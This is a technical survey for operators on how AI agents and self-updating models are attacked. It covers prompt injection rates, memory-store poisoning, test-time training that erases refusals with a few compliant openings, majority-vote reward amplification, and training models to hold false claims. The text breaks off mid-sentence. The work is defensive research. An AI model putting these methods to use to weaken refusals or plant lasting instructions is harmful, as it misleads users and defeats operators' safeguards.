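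Buyers of other models may find less published data. VentureBeat compared the security figures that three developers publish and found that only one developer reported how attack success changes between 1 and 200 attempts.

Independent tests find that models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *I-HITL* (2026) tested attacks on agents running on ten models. Attempts to remove a spending cap and to steal credentials each succeeded at least once against seven of them, and an attempt to take over an account succeeded against five. Only the Claude models resisted every attack. Qwen and DeepSeek models were the most vulnerable, and the more advanced GPT and Gemini models generally resisted better than the less advanced ones. The paper recommends using the latest models but doesn't regard a model's own resistance as a solid foundation for security, because new attacks keep appearing.

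Averages across many models are higher than the Claude figures. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that 19.6% of attack runs succeeded when judged by a language model, and 15.4% when scored by automatic checks. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 65.1% of 3,000 injection trials succeeded on industrial paperwork such as customs classification and quality inspection. Attacks that falsified the content of the output succeeded most often, at 74% to 97% depending on the task, possibly because a false entry in a form looks more like part of the job than sending a password to a stranger does.

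The testing method also affects comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent sessions and replayed each on a new model from the point where the planted text appears. An automated attacker wrote the text, which had to sit somewhere an arbitrary outsider could reasonably reach. The attacker had trained against Claude models, so a low rate for a different model may partly reflect an attack better suited to Claude. A replay also skips retrieval, so it measures m assuming the agent has already reached the page, and an operator still has to estimate r from its own search logs.

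### Defences that act while the model reads

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. They create examples in which a web page or tool output contains an instruction that conflicts with what the operator or user wants, and reward the model for following the operator or user. The model learns to treat an instruction on a page as part of the page's content. This lowers m, but not to zero. The ranking is stored in the weights, so a later update could weaken it, just as updates in Irregular's experiments removed a learned refusal. An operator therefore has to run the same injection test before and after fine-tuning.

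Other defences try to separate data from commands in the context window. The system can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them, but this works only if the model complies. In a stricter design, one model reads the page and can pass only a fixed kind of value, such as a year, to a second model that has access to tools. This prevents the first model from passing on a planted command, but it can still pass on a false value, such as the wrong opening year for the bridge.

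Defending against false claims requires comparing sources. Zhurekbay and colleagues tried five defences. Rewriting the user's query before searching had little effect. Telling the model to be sceptical of the retrieved text cut the success rate of the instruction-like passage on GPT-5.2 from 92% to 16% in one question set, but cut that of the rebuttal on Mistral-7B only from 89% to 86%. Filtering out passages that conflicted with the model's knowledge or with the other results also left attack success rates high in some tests, possibly because a passage that explains the conflict looks like a plausible correction.

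When GPT-5.2 compared the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before answering, the success rate of every attack fell to 12% or less. The same method didn't help DeepSeek-V4-flash against the rebuttal attack in that question set, which succeeded 60% of the time without it and 62% with it. The method is also likely to be weakest for recent events and obscure facts, which are the main reasons to search, because the model has too little information about them to detect a false claim.

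Voting was more consistent. The system divided the retrieved passages into groups, had the model answer from each group separately, and combined the answers. No attack then exceeded 44% on any of the six models in this test, and most rates were below 20%. A single planted page can influence only one group, but an attacker with several pages could influence more. Voting may also discard a correct answer that appears on only one genuine page.

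Permissions limit a, the share of actions that go through, and they work even when the model has been fooled. If an agent has no way to send email, a planted instruction can't make it leak data by email. Requiring confirmation for payments or password changes has a similar effect if users read what they are confirming. Permissions don't prevent a wrong year in an answer, since answering a question requires no special permission.

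Saving a note is also an action, although operators may not consider it dangerous. If an assistant can save notes after reading a web page, text planted on that page can be saved in a note and remain after the session ends.

### Attacks that last in stored memory

An attack through these saved notes, or stored memory, also works only if the assistant saves the planted note, retrieves it later, and uses it.

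In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage on six models. They planted text in 700 documents of 15 kinds, including news articles, legal filings and code, to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. Of the planted texts, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour, and 200 concerned actions that an agent should take. The attacker controlled only the document and had no access to the memory store or to later conversations.

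The researchers then started new sessions without the document. The table shows how often models saved the notes when they managed their own memory, and what happened to the notes about agent actions when a later task was on a related subject.

| Model | Saved notes about preferences and behaviour | Saved notes about agent actions | Action notes retrieved for a related task | Retrieved action notes that affected behaviour |
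|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved notes about actions, but when such notes were in its context, it acted on most of them. This may be because the notes looked like the model's own record of what the user wanted.

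Across all stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. The researchers tested the later stages on the same number of notes for every model, however few that model had saved, so multiplying the columns does not give these figures. When the later request was unrelated to the note, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

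The number of notes a model saved depended heavily on the product around it. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all of them in a set-up like OpenAI's own, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude and Gemini. When a separate program decided what to save, the rate for notes about preferences and behaviour fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They picked attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so this confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

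Instructions against saving such notes helped some models more than others. An automatically optimised instruction cut the share of preference and behaviour notes that GPT-5.5 saved from 99.8% to 1.2%, but attacks adapted to that instruction raised it to 15.2%. On Kimi K2.6, adapted attacks raised the share from 6.2% to 64.6%. Marking outside text and forbidding notes based on it cut GPT-5.5's share to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% of the notes.

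*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a planted instruction survives, using two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In one design, the agent's memory held only its recent history, so new entries eventually pushed out old ones, including ordinary injections. The paper's attack made the agent return to the malicious page and store the instruction again, and the instruction was still present after 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Blocking the page would probably have interrupted this cycle.

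The researchers also tested an agent that searches a database of past notes. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database of about 3,000 entries contained roughly 240 copies of the planted instruction, and a search that returned 50 notes typically included about 23 of those copies. Few attackers could count on 300 visits from the same agent, so this result is close to a worst case.

What the agent saved mattered more than warnings in its prompt. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved the raw history, and about 12% when it saved the model's own reflections. With three common prompt defences, including markers around outside text, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. A short summary in the model's own words therefore seems safer than a verbatim copy, though 12% is still high for an agent that can run commands.

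Filters that check records as they are saved work best on obviously harmful ones. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds. Some planted a single harmful record. Others spread the attack over several records that each looked innocent, for example by mentioning a new server in one and giving its address in another. The rest used a record that had no effect until a particular kind of task came up. Without a defence, 62.55% of the answers matched what the attacker wanted. Tool outputs and messages from other agents corrupted more answers than text typed by the user did.

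| Attack | No defence | Consistency check before saving | Several defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several records that look innocent | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| A record that waits for a certain task | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

The defences barely reduced accuracy on clean tasks, which stayed near 94%. Filters that judge each record separately will probably always struggle with the attacks in the last two rows, because the harm depends on other records or on a future task. Filters that screen web text before training must handle similar cases.

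An attack can therefore last for months without changing the weights. Suppose the page in the worked example plants a note, and 2% of the 500 readings again succeed, so that ten users have the note. If each later makes 20 related requests, and the assistant matches Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates of 94% for retrieving the note and 60% for using it, the note affects about 113 further sessions, all of which can happen after the page is gone. If each user has a separate memory, those sessions all belong to the same ten people, whereas a lasting change to shared weights could also affect users whose sessions never retrieved the page.

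### Reading, tracing and deleting a note

Stored text is easier to investigate than a weight update because a user or operator can open the memory store and read what the assistant will read. If a note contains an instruction to upload files to an unfamiliar address, they can notice it and search for other notes that contain the address.

An operator can also record the page and session each note came from. Yang and colleagues recommend attaching this information to every memory entry and checking tool calls influenced by retrieved notes. An operator who discovers a bad page can then list all the notes that came from it, including the harmless-looking ones.

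Deletion usually works too. Gao and colleagues reran tasks in which the memory had corrupted the answer, this time removing the planted records from what the model retrieved. The answer became correct in 95.7% of cases with a single harmful record, 92.2% of those with a record triggered only by a certain task, and 88.9% of those with several records. The researchers knew which records they had planted, but an operator would have to find them first, and might have to remove hundreds of copies or several notes that look harmless on their own.

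An operator can't delete what the model learned from one bad page, because weights don't store each page as a separate entry. Restoring an earlier version of the weights also removes whatever the model has learned from good pages since that version was saved.

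## Testing updates that are discarded after one answer

Test-time training can be unsafe even if the system discards each update after the answer. Later users get the original model, but the reset can't undo the answer itself or anything an agent did with the changed weights.

Resetting the weights also doesn't remove the malicious web page. In the earlier worked example, 500 queries retrieve the same page, so a system that trains on what it retrieves would repeat the update 500 times. If the update raised how often the model obeys the page from 2% to 10%, the page would affect 50 sessions instead of 10, even with a perfect reset after each one. The 10% is an invented figure, and to replace it an operator has to measure how far one temporary update can change one answer.

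*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested whether temporary updates made seven open-weights models from 2024 and 2025 answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. The attacker in these tests is the user, so any conclusion about web pages is an inference from a related setting.

### Three kinds of training text

Before each answer, the researchers trained the model for one, two, five or ten gradient steps, updating either all its weights or an adapter. They also varied the training text.

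In the mildest setting, the model trained only on the user's prompt, with the ordinary next-token loss. The prompt was a plain harmful request with no answer attached.

In the few-shot setting, the user supplied five examples. Each paired a different harmful request with the first 10 to 20 tokens of a reply agreeing to it, stopping before the reply gave any harmful information.

In the target setting, the model trained on an agreeing opening for the very request it was about to answer:

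L = −log P(opening | prompt; θ)

This can work because, once the model has begun by agreeing, the requested information is a more likely continuation than a refusal.

Antonelli and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 50 harmful requests and reported the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply. This measure suits an attacker who can keep asking, but it overstates the risk from asking once. After Llama 3 8B had trained an adapter on the prompt for two steps, 22% of requests got at least one harmful reply, but only 7.4% of all replies were harmful. The harmful replies were concentrated on a few requests. If every reply had the same 7.4% chance of being harmful, about 54% of requests (1 − (1 − 0.074)¹⁰) would have got at least one.

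### How far a few steps moved the models

The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply out of ten. The last three columns give results for adapters after five training steps.

| Model | No update | Five examples in the context window | Trained on the prompt alone | Trained on five examples | Trained on a target opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 42% | 8% | 94% | 90% |
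| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 34% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 78% | 96% |

On average, the seven models gave harmful replies 94.9% of the time after training on the five examples, but 10.9% of the time when they read the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation, without an update. Five of the seven gave no harmful replies without the update. For this kind of text, a good result from a test without training is therefore almost no evidence about how the same system behaves with training switched on. The gap would probably be smaller for false claims, because models often accept those just from reading the page.

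The result depended heavily on the number of training steps. Training all of Llama 3 8B's weights on the five examples brought it to 2% after one step, 94% after two, and 100% after five. With adapters, Llama 3 70B reached 10%, 28%, and 94% after the same numbers of steps. A reviewer who tests with fewer steps than the product uses could miss almost the whole effect.

An attacker may need only one example rather than five. Llama 3 8B reached 98% after five training steps on one example, although Gemma 7B with an adapter reached only 48% with one example. The examples also did not have to come from the same category of harm as the request. When the researchers trained four models on examples from one category, such as cybercrime, and tested them on requests from others, almost every combination exceeded 85%.

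Training on the prompt alone had a much weaker effect. Antonelli and colleagues report that it raised the average for adapters from 4% to 17%, but that figure uses the best number of steps for each model, and an operator has to choose one setting. At a fixed number of steps, the same results average 13% after one step, 10% after two, 7% after five and 6% after ten. The two largest models changed little. Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to at most 8%, which is two extra requests out of 50, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%.

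A model's size may not reliably protect it, though. On a second set of 48 requests for dangerous technical information, training on the prompt alone raised the rate for Qwen3 32B from 10% to 25%. The researchers also hadn't tuned the training settings for the two largest models. They had tuned the learning rate and adapter size for the smaller models on the target setting, so those results partly reflect choices that an operator, not an attacker, would normally make.

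No company offered test-time training as a service, so the researchers used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, with Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B. They did no tuning for the service. Training on the prompt alone produced no harmful replies from either model. Training on five examples raised GPT-OSS 120B's rate of harmful replies to 86% after five steps and 100% after ten, and the target setting reached 98%. The attack cost less than two dollars. With the examples, Qwen3 8B reached 56% after five steps but only 2% after ten, possibly because further training damaged the model.

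A change in how often the model refuses harmless requests would not reliably signal such an update. After five steps of adapter training on the examples, Qwen3 8B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 12.8% to 0.7%, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 30.0% to 57.8%.

### Broken replies that look harmful

Training several times on a short text can leave a model unable to answer properly. Some updated models repeated the opening over and over, echoed the prompt or wrote gibberish. These replies contain nothing harmful, but many begin by agreeing to the request, which can mislead an automatic judge.

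Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge, Llama 3 70B, on 300 replies that people had already labelled, and it classified 91% correctly. They then added 50 broken replies from their own experiments. The judge misclassified all 50 as harmful, so its accuracy on the combined set fell to 78%. Based on this drop, they warn that ordinary judges overestimate attack success by up to 13 percentage points.

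The 13-point difference depends on how many broken replies they added. The judge was right about 273 of the original 300 replies, or 91%. Adding 50 broken replies lowered its accuracy to 273 ÷ 350, or 78%. Adding 100 would have lowered it to 273 ÷ 400, or 68%, a drop of 23 points. The inflation in a real test could be smaller or larger than 13 points, depending on how often the update breaks the model.

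The researchers corrected for this with a second check, which tests only whether a reply is a real answer. Simple rules caught 45 of the 50 broken replies. A language model caught all 50, but its first version also rejected real answers that the benchmark had cut off mid-sentence. A revised version avoided that mistake and brought the overall accuracy to 92.3%. The researchers counted a reply toward the attack rates only if it was both a real answer and harmful.

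Tests for false claims need a similar check. A model that had trained too long on the local history page might answer almost any question with the wrong opening year for the bridge, and a test that only searched for that year would count every such reply as a successful attack. Operators should count broken replies as a separate kind of failure, because they are useless to users.

### When the reward is a majority vote

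*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when harmful requests get into the questions used for training with majority-vote rewards. The updates accumulated over at least 250 training steps without a reset between answers, so the setup is closer to a lasting update than to one discarded after each answer.

The researchers used five small Qwen and Llama models and a set of competition mathematics problems. Training on the mathematics alone changed the rate of harmful answers very little in most cases. They then added 60 harmful requests, written to get around refusals, for every 100 mathematics problems, so these requests made up 37.5% of the mixture. An outsider would find it hard to supply such a large share of the queries to a busy service.

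Each model trained on three sets of harmful requests, which gave 15 combinations. The rate of harmful answers fell in 13 of them and stayed the same in one. It rose only for Qwen2.5 1.5B on one set, from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the updates amplify whichever behaviour already dominates, which was usually refusal in these tests.

The behaviour that "dominates" need not be the most common one. Qwen2.5 0.5B gave harmful answers to 74% of the requests in one set before training and to none afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the system using only the end of each reply as its vote. Refusals tend to have less varied endings than harmful answers. If 17 of 64 replies are refusals with the same ending, refusal wins the vote unless at least 17 of the 47 harmful replies also share an ending. Software that extracted the answer differently could therefore amplify a different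 behaviour.

In all 15 combinations, the models were less accurate at mathematics than after training on mathematics alone, by 1.5 to 14 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 22.0% to 31.5% with mathematics alone, but fell from 22.0% to 18.1% when the mixture included one set of harmful requests. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases across unrelated problems. An attacker could damage a service this way even while making it refuse more requests.

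The rate of harmful answers also rose on all five models, by 2 to 16 points, when the researchers added 50 ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests. This is probably because the training rewarded following instructions in general. A system that trains on instructions could therefore become less safe even without an attacker.

Prompts that combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem did the most damage. They raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from about 1% to 45% and lowered its mathematics accuracy to 3.3%. With a different set of harmful requests, the same model's rate of harmful answers rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its original level, so the attack is not reliable. As a defense, the researchers gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. This worked on Qwen2.5 0.5B when the harmful requests were separate from the mathematics problems,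 but failed against the combined prompts, which also produced a number.

### Earlier attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first studied this kind of attack on image classifiers that adapt to each batch of images before labelling it. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that one person's images could change the labels given to another person's images. Many of these classifiers rescale each internal value z to (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. A malicious image shifts μ and σ, which changes the rescaled values for every image in the batch. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of distorted photographs, when 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong label to an image the attacker had not altered more than 92% of the time.

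Resetting the weights after the batch would not help, because the victim's image is in the same batch. Hardt and Sun's system and TTARAG avoid this problem by updating for one query at a time. An operator could reintroduce it by making one shared update for several users' queries, perhaps to save computation.

Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see the model's weights and the other users' images, as a malicious insider might. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such assumptions exaggerate the risk. Their attacker knows the original model but not its updated weights, cannot see other users' images, and has to submit malicious images while the system is running.

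Su and colleagues modified Wu and colleagues' attack to fit these rules and tested it on CIFAR10-C, a set of small distorted images. With TENT, a simple adaptation method, the error rate on other users' images rose from 19.7% to 26.0%. With CoTTA, which averages the weights over time, it rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Su and colleagues also designed a new attack that obeyed the same rules. It raised TENT's error rate to 73.9%, while CoTTA's was 17.5%. The stricter assumptions weakened the old attack but didn't make TENT safe, and the choice of update rule made more difference than hiding the current weights.

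### From a user's examples to a web page

The author of a web page has less control than the user did in Antonelli and colleagues' tests. The researchers place Hardt and Sun's retrieval system in the few-shot group because retrieved texts could replace the supplied examples, but they did not test this with retrieved pages. They also propose a detector based on shifts in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

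For a page to have the same effect, the system would have to retrieve it and use the right part as a training target. TTARAG trains only on the endings of passages, so it might use half of a planted example only as context. The effect would also have to occur in a different format. In the tests, each example included the model's own markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, whereas a retrieval system would normally train on a page as plain text. Parametric RAG's questions and answers are closer to the tested format, but the model generates their wording.

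The planted text would then have to outweigh everything else in the update. Antonelli and colleagues' attacker supplied all the training text, but a page's author might supply only one of TTARAG's three passages, or one of the 50 texts in Hardt and Sun's system, although a long page would get more training steps. None of the few-shot tests mixed the harmful examples with ordinary text, so they don't show how much effect a smaller share would have.

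Finally, weakening a model's refusals does no harm until someone makes a harmful request, and a person asking about a bridge won't make one. An attacker could get around this in at least two ways. They could publish a page and then ask a question that retrieves it, using the search engine to get examples into a training process that accepts no uploads. Or the page could weaken an agent's resistance through the update and give it a malicious instruction through the context window, without the user asking for anything harmful.

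Some evidence suggests that updates and malicious prompts reinforce each other. One strong prompt-based attack succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama 3 8B without an update and on nearly all of them after five steps of training on examples. The user wrote those prompts, so applying this result to instructions on a web page requires another inference.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (November 2026) comes closest to testing an attack by a page author, because its attacker supplies text without any replies. However, the attacker is still the user, and the updates last for a whole conversation. The chat service trains an adapter on each message after answering it. The attacker sends 11 messages that move gradually towards a harmful request, then makes the request. The model answers this request before any training on it.

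Each conversation ran once with updates and once without. Across four small models, updates raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points when the model gave its most likely reply at each point. The average increase was 22.25 points when ten replies were sampled and an attack counted as successful if at least one was harmful. On this second measure, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, which had resisted fairly well without updates, rose from 20% to 51%. An attacker therefore does not need supplied answers, although the gains were much smaller than those Antonelli and colleagues obtained with them.

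The content of the training text also mattered. In control runs, the model answered the same 11 messages but trained on harmless text on the same topic, harmful text on another topic, or unrelated harmless text. Each substitution removed most of the increase. The updates also didn't consistently help two other attacks, which avoided openly harmful messages until the end. The dependence on topic differs from the few-shot results, where examples from one category of harm weakened refusals in the others. Training on replies that comply may make the model more compliant in general, while training on requests alone may mostly affect the topic they mention. If so, a page without such replies would have to be openly harmful and close in topic to the later request to have much effect.

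There appears to be no published experiment in which the attacker is the author of a retrieved page and the system trains on that page before answering. An operator can run one by adding a harmless test page, such as the bridge page with its wrong year, to a private copy of the search index. Each question should then go to the model under five conditions:

- without the test page and without training;
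- with the page in the context window only;
- with the page in the update only;
- with the page in both;
- with the page in the context window and an update on unrelated text.

The difference between the run with the page in both the training data and the context window and the run with the page in the context window alone shows how much training adds. The run that trains on unrelated text shows whether the difference comes from the page's content or from training itself. The operator should use the product's real learning rate, number of steps and number of passages, and repeat the test with different shares of planted text. Asking each question once gives the attack's success rate for an ordinary user, while the best of ten attempts is closer to what a persistent attacker could get.

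## Testing what lasting updates learn from pages and tool outputs

When an update stays in the weights, a malicious page can affect answers long after the system has stopped fetching it. The update may teach the model a false claim, such as the wrong opening year for a bridge. If the page contains a planted instruction, the update may also make the model more likely to obey similar instructions. An operator has to test for these outcomes separately, because a model can learn the wrong year and still refuse a planted instruction to send a user's data to a stranger.

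For testing purposes, a model holds a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. Testing which facts a model holds can't replace testing its behaviour, because holding a claim only sometimes changes what the model does. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. When models trained on claims like this were given practical jobs, such as writing code for a smart oven, they generally used what they had learned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (gaming a test to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became misaligned in other ways when it later learned to hack rewards.

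### What each kind of training preserves

Suppose the history page reads "According to a plaque on the north tower, the bridge opened in 1931". Next-token training on the raw page teaches the model to produce "1931" after those words, but the model may not produce the year when someone asks when the bridge opened. Tang and colleagues note that training on raw text often fails to make facts usable. Consistent with this, Zweiger and colleagues got a gain of less than one percentage point from training on single passages.

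Rewriting the page into questions and answers keeps only the details that the rewriting model selects. That model will probably keep the year but may well drop the plaque, because "1931" is a complete answer to the question. The model being updated would then learn the claim without the detail that would let a reader doubt it.

A system can also use context distillation, in which one copy of the model answers questions with the page in its context window and another copy learns to give the same answers without the page. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork is trained this way. The method preserves how the model responds after reading the page, including any doubt about the plaque. Training on one question may teach little except the answer to that question, so Charakorn and colleagues favour training on many generated questions about each document.

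Context distillation can also preserve behavior. Charakorn and colleagues describe long-standing instructions, such as safety prompts, as prime candidates for it. The same process could preserve a planted instruction. If the copy of the model that sees a malicious page obeyed its instruction while answering, the copy trained on those answers would learn to behave the same way without the page in its context. Nobody appears to have tested this with planted text.

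The table lists what to expect from each training objective. Only the last row is based on attack experiments.

| What the model trains on | What it keeps from the page | What it may lose | What a planted instruction could teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw page | The wording, in order | The ability to use the facts in other ways | To write similar instructions |
| Rewrites, questions and answers | The selected claims, in many forms | The source, the tone and any doubt | Whatever the rewriting model makes of it |
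| Its own answers after reading the page | The way it responds after reading | Anything the questions did not cover | To act as if the instruction were always present |
| Recorded agent sessions | The actions taken after reading | The page's text, if the loss excludes it | To obey when similar text appears again |

### How much one page teaches

Tang and colleagues measured how much parametric RAG's adapters contain by testing facts the models could not already know. They collected 300 news articles published in 2025, after the models were trained, and generated 600 questions about them. Half of the questions required a single fact, and the rest required combining several. They skipped the search step and supplied the correct passages directly.

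| Model | No passage | Adapters only | Passage in the context window | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.5% | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 20.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

On Qwen2.5 7B, putting the passage in the context window raised accuracy by 54 percentage points, while the adapters raised it by 4.5. Across the three models, the gain from the adapters was between 4% and 9% of the gain from having the passage in context. On questions that combined facts, the adapters raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by only one point, but they helped the two smaller models more on these questions than on single-fact ones.

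These measurements come from a system that trains on passages, but the passages were genuine news with nothing planted in them. They suggest that one short training run on one page usually teaches a model little of its contents. However, the adapters were very small, and the researchers trained each for a single pass on one rewrite and three question-answer pairs. Zweiger and colleagues' system learned much more from a passage by generating more varied training text.

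An adapter produced by a hypernetwork may contain nothing useful from the page. Tang and colleagues also tested DyP-RAG, a version of parametric RAG that generates its adapters this way. The two smaller models did no better with it than with no passage. Its adapters for passages from different articles were almost as similar as those for passages from the same article, so the hypernetwork seemed to produce much the same adapter whatever it read. Doc-to-LoRA, which also uses a hypernetwork, came much closer to the score a model gets by reading the text directly, though on a different test. The type of system doesn't show how much it learns from a page, so an operator should measure this with facts that are new to the model.

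The combination of adapters and text did best, which matters because a self-adapting retrieval system often uses both. But some of this gain may have come from learning how to answer questions, since the adapters were trained on question-answer pairs. To check, Tang and colleagues trained one general adapter on 400 examples drawn from many documents and compared it with the document-specific ones, this time on standard multi-step reasoning questions. With the correct passages in the context window, Qwen2.5 7B scored 67.3% on HotpotQA. The general adapter raised this to 73.0% and the document adapters to 80.7%, so more than 40% of the improvement could have come from practice at the task. On another question set, Qwen2.5 1.5B did better with the general adapter (47.3%) than with the document adapters (40.0%). Any test of a poisoned update needs a similar comparison with a general adapter.

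### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that has learned a fact in one direction may be unable to recall it in the other. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context window or through fine-tuning. In one set, about fictional celebrities, the model saw each name followed by a description during fine-tuning, then had to choose which of four names matched a given description.

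The model chose correctly almost every time with the training set in its context window, but almost never after fine-tuning, which is far worse than guessing. It had learned to favour names that had appeared as training targets, whatever the description. In the bridge example, a model fine-tuned on "the bridge opened in 1931" might give that wrong year when asked when the bridge opened, but fail to name the bridge when asked what opened in 1931.

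The gap was smaller when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues created 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of categories, using nonsense words so the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model reversed some facts correctly, perhaps because other statements in them gave it another way to reach the answer. Planted pages that support one another could similarly teach a claim better than one sentence repeated in isolation.

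Rewriting the documents removed much of the remaining gap. The researchers had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and draw inferences by reading each document alongside the others. Fine-tuning on this enlarged set often worked better than putting the original text in the context window. These experiments involved no attacker, but the same rewriting would probably spread a planted claim rather than weaken it, by teaching the model consequences that the page's author never wrote down. An operator who adds a rewriting step to make training more effective should expect it to make training on false claims more effective too.

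### How firmly models hold trained-in falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of training a model thoroughly on false claims. They ranked 24 claims by plausibility, from invented events set after the model's original training to egregious errors such as a wrong law of gravity. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents in many styles, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. For comparison, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best one on the original model.

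Prompting and training both made the model use most of the claims in practical tasks and in estimates that depended on them indirectly. The researchers also challenged the claims by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave the claim up, while the trained model usually kept it unless it was egregious, and sometimes tried to convince its opponent.

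Longer reasoning had almost no effect on the false claims either. The researchers varied how long Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, thought before each answer, and they asked it to look for contradictions. It switched from one version of a fact to the other in 10% of cases or fewer. An operator shouldn't expect a reasoning model to correct a poisoned update by thinking about it.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activations with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the false claims as true, whether the model had learned them from a prompt or from training. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with examples of implanted claims, identified most of these claims as false. However, it missed all the false claims learned from training about events after the original training, and three of the five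 about earlier events. The plausible claims were thus the hardest to detect, so a probe might also miss a wrong opening year for an obscure bridge.

An operator can estimate a claim's plausibility before training. The model's ratings of the claims from 1 to 10 poorly predicted how well they would take hold. The probability it gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question was a better predictor, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. An operator could use this probability to choose false claims for a test set.

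These results come from a related setting and are close to a worst case, since few attackers could supply half of the training text. The model began to learn the claims with thousands of documents, but the researchers could use far fewer for plausible claims if they repeated each document more often. A system that trains on the same page every week also repeats its training text.

In model families ranging from one billion to 72 billion weights, the false claims were fixed at least as firmly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for later ones.

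Training can also stop a model from telling users where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3 8B a false fact in its prompt. When the original model went along with the fact, it almost always said that the prompt was the source. A model trained on documents about the fact usually asserted it as its own knowledge, and was less likely to back down when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Without an attribution such as "according to the local history site", a user who is given the date 1931 doesn't know which source to check.

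Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, each time with the relevant fact in the prompt, and then tested it on new facts. Before training, the model accepted such a fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the rate might be lower for facts from other sources. The experiment suggests that repeatedly training a model to continue documents whose content is already in its context may teach it a general habit of repeating what it reads as its own knowledge, including from pages it never trained on.

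### Whether models discount unreliable sources

When a model reads a claim and its source together, the source can affect the model's answer. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) summarises research in which models consistently preferred some named sources to others and adjusted their trust based on each source's record. There is some evidence that training can preserve these judgements.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They then fine-tuned a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on definitions that matched an alias to a person and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. One source's definitions always agreed with the questions and answers, and the other's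 never did.

In a second round of training, both sources supplied new definitions, with no questions or answers. All the new definitions were correct, so any difference in what the model learned had to come from the sources' records. The model later answered slightly more questions correctly about aliases that the reliable source had defined. The first round had taught it to learn more from that source.

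A little calculus shows how this can happen. If a gradient step on a document d has learning rate η, the loss on a question q changes by about

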